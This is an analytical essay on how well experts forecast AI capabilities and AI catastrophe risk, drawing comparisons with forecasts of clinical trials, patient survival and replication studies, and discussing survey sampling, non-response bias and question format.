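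LEAP's experts answered a similar question in August and September 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that their median forecast gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. If an event happens, a 10% forecast has a squared error of 0.81, more than three times the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

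Many of those who gave low chances had reasoned from a base rate of one problem solved by mathematicians in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same, which may be a coincidence. For the next five years, the median expert therefore gave AI about the same chance as the past rate implies for mathematicians working without it. Using past frequencies is normally good practice, but it failed here because AI was now doing the mathematics.

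Some panelists also gave low forecasts because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made a "yes" by 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI achieved. Their forecasts may therefore have been less wrong about mathematics than they look. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, also required more than a proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, but for an AI "operating independently" whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof might not count, since Alpöge describes guiding Claude's approach, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

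### Short-run accuracy and views on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each XPT participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had agreed about the risk of extinction, their view would have deserved extra weight.

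A real link could still exist. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores on a few dozen questions are also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. A score's reliability is the share of the differences in scores that reflects lasting differences in skill, and the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of that share. If the reliability were 0.25, a figure chosen only for illustration, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15 and might well go unnoticed, though a strong link would be harder to miss.

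Most of the resolved questions were not about AI, either. Someone good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may know nothing useful about AI in 2100. Epoch AI looked at a narrower version of the question and also found little difference in accuracy on the 2025 questions between people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 and people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

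For now, nobody can use a track record to choose between someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10%. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Clinical trials, AI capabilities and AI catastrophe

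Forecasts of what AI will be able to do differ greatly from forecasts of the harm it will cause, and comparing medicine with "AI forecasting" as a whole hides this difference. In most respects, forecasts of AI capabilities fall between forecasts of clinical trial results and forecasts of catastrophes.

| | Clinical trials | AI capabilities | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar events | Thousands, mostly separate | Many, but the same advances drive most of them | One, which may be impossible to repeat |
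| Wait for the answer | Usually a few years | Weeks to decades | Decades, or no end date |
| Usual probabilities | Moderate | Anything from 0% to 100% | From below 0.1% to about 10% in LEAP |
| Base rate | 40% to 50% positive in recent studies | Short trends that can change speed | None |
| Effect of forecasts on the event | Small once the trial has begun | Some, through investment | Possibly large, through precautions |
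| Questions scored so far | About 150 trials in the studies described above | A few dozen | None |

Small probabilities may make AI forecasters harder to judge than the long wait does. Suppose one doctor gives a trial a 70% chance of a positive result and another gives it 30%, and you start out trusting them equally. If the trial is positive, you should put 70% of your trust in the first doctor. Now suppose one AI expert gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.1% chance and another gives it 10%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, your trust should move only from 50–50 to about 53–47 in favor of the first expert.

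Similar events would help, but you would need many of them. Rejecting a claimed risk of 5% at the usual standard of evidence would take 59 independent cases without a catastrophe, and rejecting a claimed risk of 1% would take 299. Drug researchers can collect that many cases, but nobody can for a global catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

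A forecast can also change the event it predicts. In medicine this happens mostly before a trial starts, because doctors who were nearly certain of the answer would not run the trial. Once the trial is under way, random assignment and a primary outcome fixed in advance leave little room for expectations to alter the result. Predictions about individual patients are different, since a doctor who expects a patient to die may stop treatment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists such feedback among the limitations of forecasting AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

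Because a forecast of harm can prompt action that prevents the harm, it is unclear how to interpret the number an expert gives. Suppose an expert thinks that catastrophe has a 10% chance if governments do nothing and a 2% chance if they take strong precautions, which the expert considers 60% likely. The expert's overall forecast should be 5.2%. A colleague with the same beliefs might answer 10% as a warning about the present course, and another might answer 2% because they assume that governments will act. If the warning works and no catastrophe follows, the person who said 10% will have the worst score of the three.

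### How good a guide medicine is

The medical evidence is still worth taking seriously because trial investigators and AI researchers are alike in several ways. Both know their subject in far more detail than general forecasters do. Both have built careers on the work they are asked to judge, in fields where results regularly surprise the people closest to them. They also get little practice at forecasting, because their jobs don't normally require them to write down probabilities and check them later. If oncologists gave widely varying forecasts without knowing which trials would succeed, the likely cause is how experts turn knowledge into numbers, and there's no obvious reason why that should affect only oncologists.

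Much of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from geopolitical tournaments, the usual alternative to evidence from medicine, but these tournaments are also a weaker guide to AI forecasting than they seem. In XPT, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than domain experts to all four of the AI results. Their success in geopolitics did not give them an advantage in forecasting a fast-moving technology. This makes evidence about how technical experts judge technical questions more valuable, even if it concerns a different technology.

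One argument against applying the medical record to AI is that medicine is more stable. For decades, new treatments have beaten standard ones a little over half the time, so a doctor with no special insight can forecast fairly well by remembering that figure. Ethical rules help keep it stable by discouraging trials whose results are too predictable. AI has no such rule, and its trends speed up and slow down. The experts who relied on 25 years of mathematical history were badly wrong, even though they used the approach one would have learned from a study of trial forecasts.

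A second difference is that an investigator is usually predicting one trial that they designed and run, while an AI researcher in ESPAI is predicting the combined work of a whole field, including companies whose plans and best systems are secret. The trial studies also don't test how people handle very small probabilities, such as one in a thousand. Someone who can judge whether a chance is closer to 40% or 60% may still be unable to judge whether it is closer to 0.1% or 1%.

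Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different uses of the evidence. The argument from human judgement supports using medicine's methods, such as scoring experts against a simple benchmark and testing whether a training session helps. It is most convincing for capability questions that resolve within a few years and have moderate probabilities. The argument from stability is a reason not to apply medicine's numbers to AI. A Brier score of 0.25 on trials doesn't predict how a panel will score on AI, and an adjustment that would have improved doctors' forecasts could make AI researchers' forecasts worse.

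### The direction of the errors

The clearest example of such an adjustment is a correction for optimism. Principal investigators expected too much of their own trials, so a funder could improve their forecasts by lowering them. The same correction would have made the forecasts of XPT's domain experts less accurate. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to AI results that all occurred, and subtracting 20 points, for example, would have left 4.6%.

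The contrast may depend on whose work people are forecasting. The 137 oncologists were, if anything, slightly too pessimistic about trials in their subspecialty. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a principal investigator is a company head predicting their own company's products. Todd found that company leaders were the main group to have been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, though not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Perhaps people in both fields overrate their own projects but not their field as a whole. These results fit that explanation, but Todd's comparison is informal, and XPT's experts did overrate climate technology.

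The way people revise AI forecasts also suggests that the forecasts have been too low. A forecaster who has taken everything into account can't know in advance which way the next revision will go, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. One large revision can reflect surprising news, but several in the same direction suggest that people keep reacting too little. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 13 years earlier in the 2023 ESPAI than in the survey a year before. The passing of time alone can't explain this, because a year without the event should move the expected date later, if at all.

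LEAP's panelists moved the same way. In 2025 and again nine months later, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Even people known for expecting very fast progress have moved their dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the recent speed-up of AI research by AI "very unexpected". One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

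The next forecast won't necessarily be too low. Survey designers could raise everyone's forecasts to correct for past caution, but experts who have just been surprised may already have made that correction. The 421 forecasters for 2025 included many who had, and the group's median forecast for FrontierMath was less than a point from the result.

### Why a capability record can't score harm forecasts

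It would be easy to reason that experts underestimated AI's abilities and so must be underestimating its dangers. But a forecast of harm combines a belief about how fast AI will progress with a belief about what will happen if it does. In LEAP's survey on major risks, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Leaving out the middle scenario for simplicity, and writing r for the chance of rapid progress,

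chance of catastrophe = 2% × (1 − r) + 10% × r

If r is 20%, the answer is 3.6%. If the record of past underestimates persuades you to raise r to 60%, the answer becomes 6.8%. This is a legitimate use of the capability record, but it doesn't change the 2% or the 10%. Mathematics and programming scores would not show whether the 10% should have been 1% or 50%.

The closest thing to a scored forecast of danger comes from Epoch AI's 2025 survey, in which people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is about 0.26, close to what answering 50% every time would earn, though three questions are too few to show much. The ratings also describe what a model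 could help someone do, not whether anyone has come to harm.

LEAP now asks questions about actual harm that researchers could score. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Both groups think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by then. The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

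Answers to questions like these will start to show whether experts overestimate or underestimate the damage AI does at a given level of ability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the newest wave, which adds forecasts of benefits such as longer lives. Researchers could eventually use these to check whether the same people misjudge benefits and harms in opposite directions. A good record on cybercrime would at least be a record of forecasting harm, but it would be weak evidence about extinction, since the causes and safeguards are different.

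## Choosing whom to ask

Until forecasts of harm have a track record, the result of an AI risk survey depends heavily on who answers it. In three exercises between 2022 and 2026, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something close to it was 0.38% among superforecasters, 5% among published AI researchers and 25% among leading figures in AI safety. The questions were also worded differently, but the difference in respondents probably explains much of the gap.

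### People with a stake in the answer

Benjamin and colleagues asked principal investigators to make forecasts about their own trials. On average, the investigators were too optimistic on all three questions.

| | Positive result | Full recruitment | On-time closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known answer | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Median forecast | 66% | 90% | 80% |
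| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score for stating the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

More than half of the investigators put the chance of full recruitment at 90% or higher. Of the trials that investigators thought more likely than not to recruit fully, 48% did. Of the trials they thought more likely than not to close on time, 14% did.

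The investigators' forecasts of whether trials would close on time had a Brier score of 0.52. Since 13.4% of trials did so, the uncertainty component is 0.116, and the published calibration error is 0.406. These two components add up to the whole score, so resolution was close to zero. The investigators were far too optimistic about their schedules and had almost no idea which trials would close on time. The same calculation for positive results gives a resolution of about 0.06, so those forecasts were more informative.

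The study can't show whether having a stake made investigators optimistic, because it had no comparison group of outsiders forecasting the same trials. A stake also doesn't obviously explain why the error was smallest for the question investigators presumably care about most, whether the treatment works. That forecast was 16 points too high, against 36 for recruitment and 59 for timing. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the timing errors to the planning fallacy, the common habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. They also point out that in the earlier study of neurologists, people involved in a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were. And some investigators may have wanted to sound confident in an email to strangers, whatever they privately believed.

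Selection could produce much of the optimism about results without any wishful thinking. Suppose every trial has a 43% chance of success, and scientists' private estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 20 points. If only the scientists whose estimate is above 43% go ahead with their trials, their estimates will average 59%, almost exactly what the investigators gave. Real selection is not this strict, since 16 of the 104 investigators gave their own trial a chance of 10% or less. But the same bias can arise in any group that people join because of what they believe.

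Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous is more likely to work in AI safety. They may refuse to work for a company that builds it, or join one to try to make it safer. So it's hard to predict whether an employee's stake will raise or lower their risk estimate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development outruns people's ability to understand or control it. A survey designer who raised company employees' risk estimates to offset their financial interest could easily make the estimates less accurate.

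### Doctors who know their patients

Doctors' attachment to their patients is another kind of stake. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. The doctors gave the estimates to the researchers, not the patients, so they had no need to be kind. The analysis covers 343 doctors and 468 patients. Only 20% of the estimates were within a third of the actual survival time; 63% were too long and 17% too short.

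On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. Patients who died within days raised that average a lot, because even a forecast of a few weeks was many times too long for them. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports a median prediction of 77 days and a median survival of 24 days, so a factor of about three better describes the typical error.

Christakis and Lamont also found that doctors who knew their patients better made more errors, and they suggested asking "disinterested" colleagues for a second opinion. Each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of an overly pessimistic estimate, relative to a correct one, by 12%, which doesn't really support the common reading that attachment breeds false hope. Doctors who were too pessimistic had also examined the patient more recently, 7.5 days earlier on average, compared with 19.5 days for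 those who were right. Perhaps having recently seen a very sick patient makes a doctor gloomier. It could also be luck, because the analysis tested about fifteen characteristics against two kinds of error, and one or two of those thirty tests should look significant by chance.

Oncologists in Sydney did much better with patients they had only just met. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005) found that their survival estimates for 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer were well calibrated. But they also answered a different question, which was how long the longest-lived 10%, 50% and 90% of *similar* patients would survive. That question makes a doctor think about past cases, so the good result may have little to do with how well they knew the patients.

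*Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* found that, for the same intensive care patients, doctors predicted hospital deaths better than surrogates, the people who make decisions for patients too ill to do so. Surrogates were usually too optimistic. They have a larger emotional stake than doctors but also know less medicine, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

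Doctors aren't always too optimistic. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, both doctors and nurses overestimated deaths. Among patients they gave less than a 60% chance of survival, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher than they predicted. Researchers who studied more than 8,000 seriously ill hospital patients, writing for CancerNetwork, disputed that doctors are systematically optimistic. A survey designer can reasonably expect people with a stake to be biased, but shouldn't assume the direction or size of the bias without measuring it.

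### Specialists, senior scientists and confident people

When people disagree about AI risk, they often defer to whoever has worked most closely on the subject. Forecasts by cancer researchers provide a test of this approach. In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, independent laboratories repeated experiments from prominent papers. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected forecasts of the first six repeats of experiments on mice with tumours. They recruited 138 experts and, for comparison, 58 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Participants estimated the chance that each repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and the chance that the effect would be at least as large.

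The experts typically gave a 75% chance of a significant result and a 50% chance of an equally large effect. Five of the six results were out when the team scored the forecasts, and none of the five succeeded on either measure. The experts' Brier score for significance was 0.55, more than double the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, and only 4% of them did better than that. They scored 0.26 for the size of the effect.

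The team had found the experts by searching for papers that cited or resembled one of the six studies, so it knew which experiments were closest to each person's own work. The experts did worse on those experiments, with a Brier score for significance of 0.61, against 0.52 on the others (higher is worse), although the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. People who were more confident also did worse (the correlation between confidence and the Brier score for significance was 0.36). Those with a higher h-index, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite it, did slightly better. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The correlation between the h-index and the Brier score was −0.15, which explains about 2% of the variation in scores.

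All three comparisons have a serious problem. Every experiment failed, so the squared error of a forecast f is f², and ranking forecasters by accuracy is the same as ranking them by pessimism. Someone who knew no biology and said 0% every time would have had a perfect score. Specialists would get their published score of 0.61 by always saying 78%, and others would get their 0.52 by always saying 72%. If every experiment had succeeded, those same forecasts would have scored 0.05 and 0.08, and specialists would have been the more accurate group. The study shows that specialists and confident people expected more success and that highly cited scientists expected less, but it can't show which of them can tell a sound experiment from a weak one.

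The finding that cancer researchers as a whole were too optimistic is better supported. If each repeat had a 75% chance of success, five independent repeats would all fail about once in 1,000 tries. Critics have argued that the replication teams followed their protocols too rigidly, and if all five repeats shared a weakness, their results would not be fully independent. But the forecasters were predicting what those teams would find, so they should have allowed for that.

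DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, avoid the problem of a single shared outcome by analysing 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. As in the cancer study, forecasters expected larger effects than researchers found, and confident forecasters were less accurate. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and academics did only slightly better than other people. Because the results varied from project to project, a habit of pessimism can't explain these comparisons as easily.

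Other studies partly disagree. In an experiment on how incentives affect effort, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found that academics' field, rank and citations were unrelated to their accuracy, but that more confident academics were slightly more accurate. The UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments in which social scientists made monthly forecasts for a year and were no more accurate than members of the public. Among the scientists, however, those with expertise in the subject did better. Specialist knowledge may therefore help more when people have time to work with past data than when they give a quick answer to an unfamiliar question.

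The evidence on seniority is just as mixed. In the Chicago study, the most experienced quarter of doctors made far fewer errors in both directions, but this difference appeared only after Christakis and Lamont adjusted for other characteristics. In the two intensive care studies, senior doctors predicted outcomes no better than junior ones. In the study of ventilated patients, junior doctors had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for senior doctors and 0.74 for nurses.

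Past accuracy is the best-supported reason for choosing one forecaster over another. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. They also describe a panel of motivated repeat forecasters who were more accurate, although people who returned without joining such a panel were not. An AI survey can use past accuracy to choose whom to ask about next year's capabilities, because those forecasts can soon be scored. Past accuracy helps much less with questions about extinction, since the most accurate XPT participants held no distinctive view of the risks.

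### Whoever replies

Even a carefully chosen list of invitees can produce an unrepresentative sample, because most of them won't answer. The response rate was 16.7% among the principal investigators, 6% among the cancer experts, and about 15% in the 2023 ESPAI.

Benjamin and colleagues compared their sample of investigators with 100 randomly chosen non-respondents. The two groups had similar h-indices, but cancer trials made up 43% of the non-respondents' trials and only 12% of the respondents' trials with a known primary outcome. Part of that gap arose after the survey, because many trials had not reported results in time. The team scored the main forecast for only 2.3% of the trials whose investigators it had invited. Comparing h-indices and trial types also can't show whether investigators who were optimistic about their trials were more willing to reply.

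Critics of ESPAI similarly suspect that researchers who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about its future, which would inflate the 5% median. AI Impacts defends its methods in detail in its *FAQ*. The organisers wrote to every eligible author they could reach, about 20,000 people. They paid $50, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because they saw the questions about extinction.

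AI Impacts' best argument comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. Only 10.3% of all respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about the matter "a little" or "very little", the median probability they gave for extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%. Someone who had hardly considered the topic seems unlikely to have taken the survey to raise an alarm about it.

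A check on people who replied can deal with enthusiasts, but it can't detect people who refused because they think the whole subject is misguided. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one such refusal. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because many took what Dietterich considered a doomer's perspective.

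It's possible to work out how many such people it would take to matter. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile of the answers was still 5%, so at most 45% of respondents gave less than that. If the share was exactly 45%, researchers who put the risk at 5% or more would only have to be 22% likelier to reply than the rest for the true median to fall below 5%. If they were twice as likely to reply, only 38% of all the researchers invited would hold that view. A difference of 22% isn't far-fetched. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia at 84% of it. (The second group gave higher risk estimates, so getting more of them to reply would push the answer up.)

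A poll of non-respondents suggested that about 10% of them stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts thinks the true share is probably lower. If it was 10%, all of those people would have given less than 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, then 49.7% of researchers would be below 5%, and the median would narrowly avoid falling below that figure. But only twelve people replied to the poll, and two of them gave their opinions as one reason among others. On the same assumptions, a share of two in twelve would put 53% of researchers, and therefore the median, below 5%.

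People who opened the survey but answered no questions are less of a concern. They were about 15% of those who looked at the questions, or roughly 490 people. Even if all of them would have given a very low number, their answers would have lowered the median only to the current 41st percentile.

The defence is good enough to support the claim that a large share of AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Its support for the exact figure is weaker, and a true median of 2% or 3% wouldn't be very surprising. AI Impacts is right that 15% is a normal response rate for a survey of this size, citing an analysis in which the expected rate for lists of over 20,000 people was about 10%, but a normal response rate can still leave a large bias. With 85% of the answers missing, the data alone are compatible with anything from 8% to 93% of researchers putting the risk at 5% or more.

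Readers should ask for the same information whenever a survey claims to describe the field. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Before treating that as the opinion of AI researchers in general, readers would want to know how many people the organisers invited and how many answered.

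### Medians of 0.38%, 5% and 25%

Here are the AI risk figures again, with the questions respondents were asked. The third row covers the 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit on existential risk who agreed to share their survey answers publicly.

| Group | What they put a probability on | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
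| AI authors, ESPAI 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The superforecasters had the narrowest question. If they thought AI was several times as likely to take power from humanity permanently as to kill everyone, their answer to ESPAI's question might have been well above 1%. The summit question was broader in another way because it didn't mention AI. One person there said most of their estimate came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction alone below 10%. The dates also matter, since AI advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026.

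The missing deadline in ESPAI probably matters less, because AI Impacts gave some respondents a version limited to the next 100 years and their median was also 5%. The 5% and the 25% are therefore fairly comparable, apart from the years between them and the risks that don't involve AI.

XPT provides a cleaner comparison because its AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same extinction question in the same year. The specialists' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median, and the wording can't explain that difference. Individual answers varied far more than the group medians did. Without the few answers of zero, the middle 90% ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

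The 25% estimate has the same weakness as the principal investigators' forecasts. People rarely devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, so a high median at a summit on existential risk partly reflects who attends. The organisers acknowledged this. One critic added that they had chosen the guests partly for their outlook and had circulated essays by prominent members of the group beforehand. The organisers replied that many guests probably answered before reading the essays. The estimate could still be right, since people who have studied a danger for years may well understand it better than others do. But we can't tell from the survey whether the guests held their opinion because of what they knew or joined the group because they already held it.

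The superforecasters in XPT aren't a neutral panel either. They were chosen for their success at forecasting geopolitical events, where they may have learned to expect little change. That would fit their low forecasts of AI progress.

### A sampling rule

A sensible rule would be to draw a few hundred names at random from a public list of AI authors and follow up with those people until most have answered. It would also be sensible to survey each group with a special interest separately, using the same questions in the same month.

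A public list keeps the organisers' own opinions out of the selection, and anyone can check who was eligible. ESPAI already does this well, but it could spend its money on fewer people. AI Impacts paid out about $100,000 in 2023, at $50 each for some 2,000 respondents, and the same sum would offer 300 people $333 each. Christakis and Lamont completed their four-minute telephone survey for 77% of eligible patients, and doctors refused for only 2%. If an AI survey had the same response rate, and 55% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, the share among everyone invited would be between 42% and 65%, with a sampling error of about six points in either direction. That is far more informative than a range of 8% to 93%, even though the sample is less than a tenth of the size. AI researchers may be harder to reach than doctors who have just referred a patient, so it would be wise to try the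 higher payment on 50 people first. AI Impacts also suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

The special groups should include safety researchers, employees of AI companies and forecasters with a good record. Each group may know something that typical authors don't, and many company employees don't publish. But organisers should leave these groups' answers out of the main figure. If they pool everyone, the median will depend on how many people they happened to invite from each group, and no one knows what the right mix would be.

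Job titles, citation counts and self-rated confidence are poor grounds for inviting people or giving their answers extra weight. They are still worth recording, along with each person's employer and financial interests, because they are easy to collect and later results may show that some matter. Every group should also answer a set of questions that will resolve within a year or two, so that surveyors can use their scores in the next round.

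Surveys should ask company employees to forecast their rivals' products as well as their own. If employees overrate only their own company's products, their stake in the company is the likely cause, but if they overrate rivals' products too, the problem is how they see the field. Benjamin and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because each investigator forecast only the trial they were running.

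## Wording the question and the answer format

Asking the same people in a different way can change a survey's result as much as asking different people. The best medical evidence on this comes from PiPS2, which followed 1,833 people in England and Wales who had incurable cancer and had recently started palliative care (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*). Half of them lived for less than about 45 days. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse separately predicted the length of survival by choosing one of ten bands, from a week or less to more than 12 weeks. Each then estimated the chance that the patient would still be alive after 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days.

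Counting only exact hits misses most of what the clinicians knew about their patients' survival. Doctors chose the right band for 32.3% of patients and nurses for 33.5%, while choosing "more than 12 weeks" every time would have been right for 34.6%. But the clinicians could clearly tell patients who would live longer from those who would die sooner. Of the 554 patients doctors expected to live more than 12 weeks, 68% lived that long, compared with only one of the 122 they expected to live a week or less.

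The two formats also imply different numbers of deaths. Using bands, the doctors predicted 122 deaths in the first week, but their probabilities for the same patients add up to about 308. The actual number was 251. Their bands implied 884 deaths in the first eight weeks, when 1,014 patients died. Their probabilities for 60 days add up to 1,043 deaths, and 1,041 patients died. So the same doctors look too optimistic when they use bands, but when they give probabilities they look slightly too pessimistic at one week and almost exactly right at 60 days.

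This can happen even if the doctors are perfectly consistent. Suppose ten patients each have a 30% chance of dying within a week. A doctor's best guess for each is a longer survival, so the doctor will put none of them in the band for death within a week, though about three will die in that time. A survey that asks AI researchers for a single year has the same problem. If a hundred researchers each see a 30% chance of some milestone by 2030, none will name 2030 or any earlier year, and a newspaper could truthfully report that no expert expects the milestone by then.

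### How quickly doctors' skill fades

The doctors' average probabilities were close to the actual survival rate at every date. That alone doesn't prove much, because giving every patient a 43% chance of living 60 days would have matched the average equally well. The Brier scores (lower is better) show that the doctors knew something about individual patients.

| Days | Patients alive | Doctors' average forecast | Doctors' Brier score | Brier score for stating the survival rate | Published index | Recalculated index |
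|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 95.5% | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 90.6% | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 86.3% | 83.2% | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 60.3% | 58.2% | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 43.2% | 43.1% | 0.183 | 0.245 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The last two columns need some explanation. Stone and colleagues report an Index of Predictive Accuracy, which they define as

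1 − (clinicians' Brier score) / (Brier score for giving every patient the overall survival rate)

An index of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than stating the base rate. If a share p of the patients survive, the denominator of the fraction should be p(1 − p). At seven days, that is 0.863 × 0.137 = 0.118, which gives an index of 0.41 rather than the published 0.92.

The published figures appear to come from dividing by p instead, which reproduces every one of them, for both doctors and nurses, to within about 0.002. But p is the Brier score of someone who gives every patient a 0% chance of surviving, and that score is easy to beat when 97.5% of the patients are still alive.

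The published index falls steadily from almost perfect to 0.58, but the recalculated one is highest at a week and then falls to 0.25. Most of the rise in the doctors' Brier scores therefore came from questions becoming harder for everyone, including someone who knew only the base rate. The recalculated one-day figure is very uncertain because only about 46 patients had died by then. Given the published confidence interval for the Brier score, it could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. The fall after the first week is better supported, and the nurses' recalculated index also drops, from 0.40 at a week to 0.18 at 60 days.

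An AI survey needs a separate benchmark for each date it covers, because a good record on one-year questions is weak evidence of experts' skill on twenty-year questions.

Other medical studies also favour probabilities, but their evidence is weak. In the studies covered by *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, clinicians chose the right band between 23% and 78% of the time. Even with only two bands, the figure was 78% in one study and 32% in another. The four studies that used probabilities had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78, but the patients and methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results. In *The Accuracy of Probabilistic Versus Temporal Clinician Prediction of Survival*, Hui, Kilgore and colleagues (2011) asked 8 doctors and 20 nurses to predict the survival of 151 patients both as a time and as a probability. The probabilities were significantly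 more accurate, but the researchers had to define accuracy differently for each format.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI uses two formats to ask when an event will happen, and both ask for points on a probability distribution. Half of the respondents estimate the probability that the event will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same distribution in either format.

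In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the estimated chance of machines outperforming people at every task reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group. The survey's best-known date, 2047, combines the two groups' answers with equal weight. The fixed-years question had also produced later dates in the previous rounds.

Part of the gap may come from how the team turns answers into dates. People in the fixed-years group never name the year in which the chance reaches 50%, so the team infers it by fitting a gamma curve, a flexible curve that always climbs to 100% eventually. Suppose a researcher gives chances of 10%, 19% and 41% for the three dates. A gamma curve passes through all three points and reaches 50% after 66 years, 16 years beyond the last date in the question. If the researcher thinks there is a good chance that the event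 will never happen, the 66-year estimate means very little.

The numbers in the question may also influence people's answers. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may take that as the sensible range, and someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% has to accept that the event will almost certainly happen.

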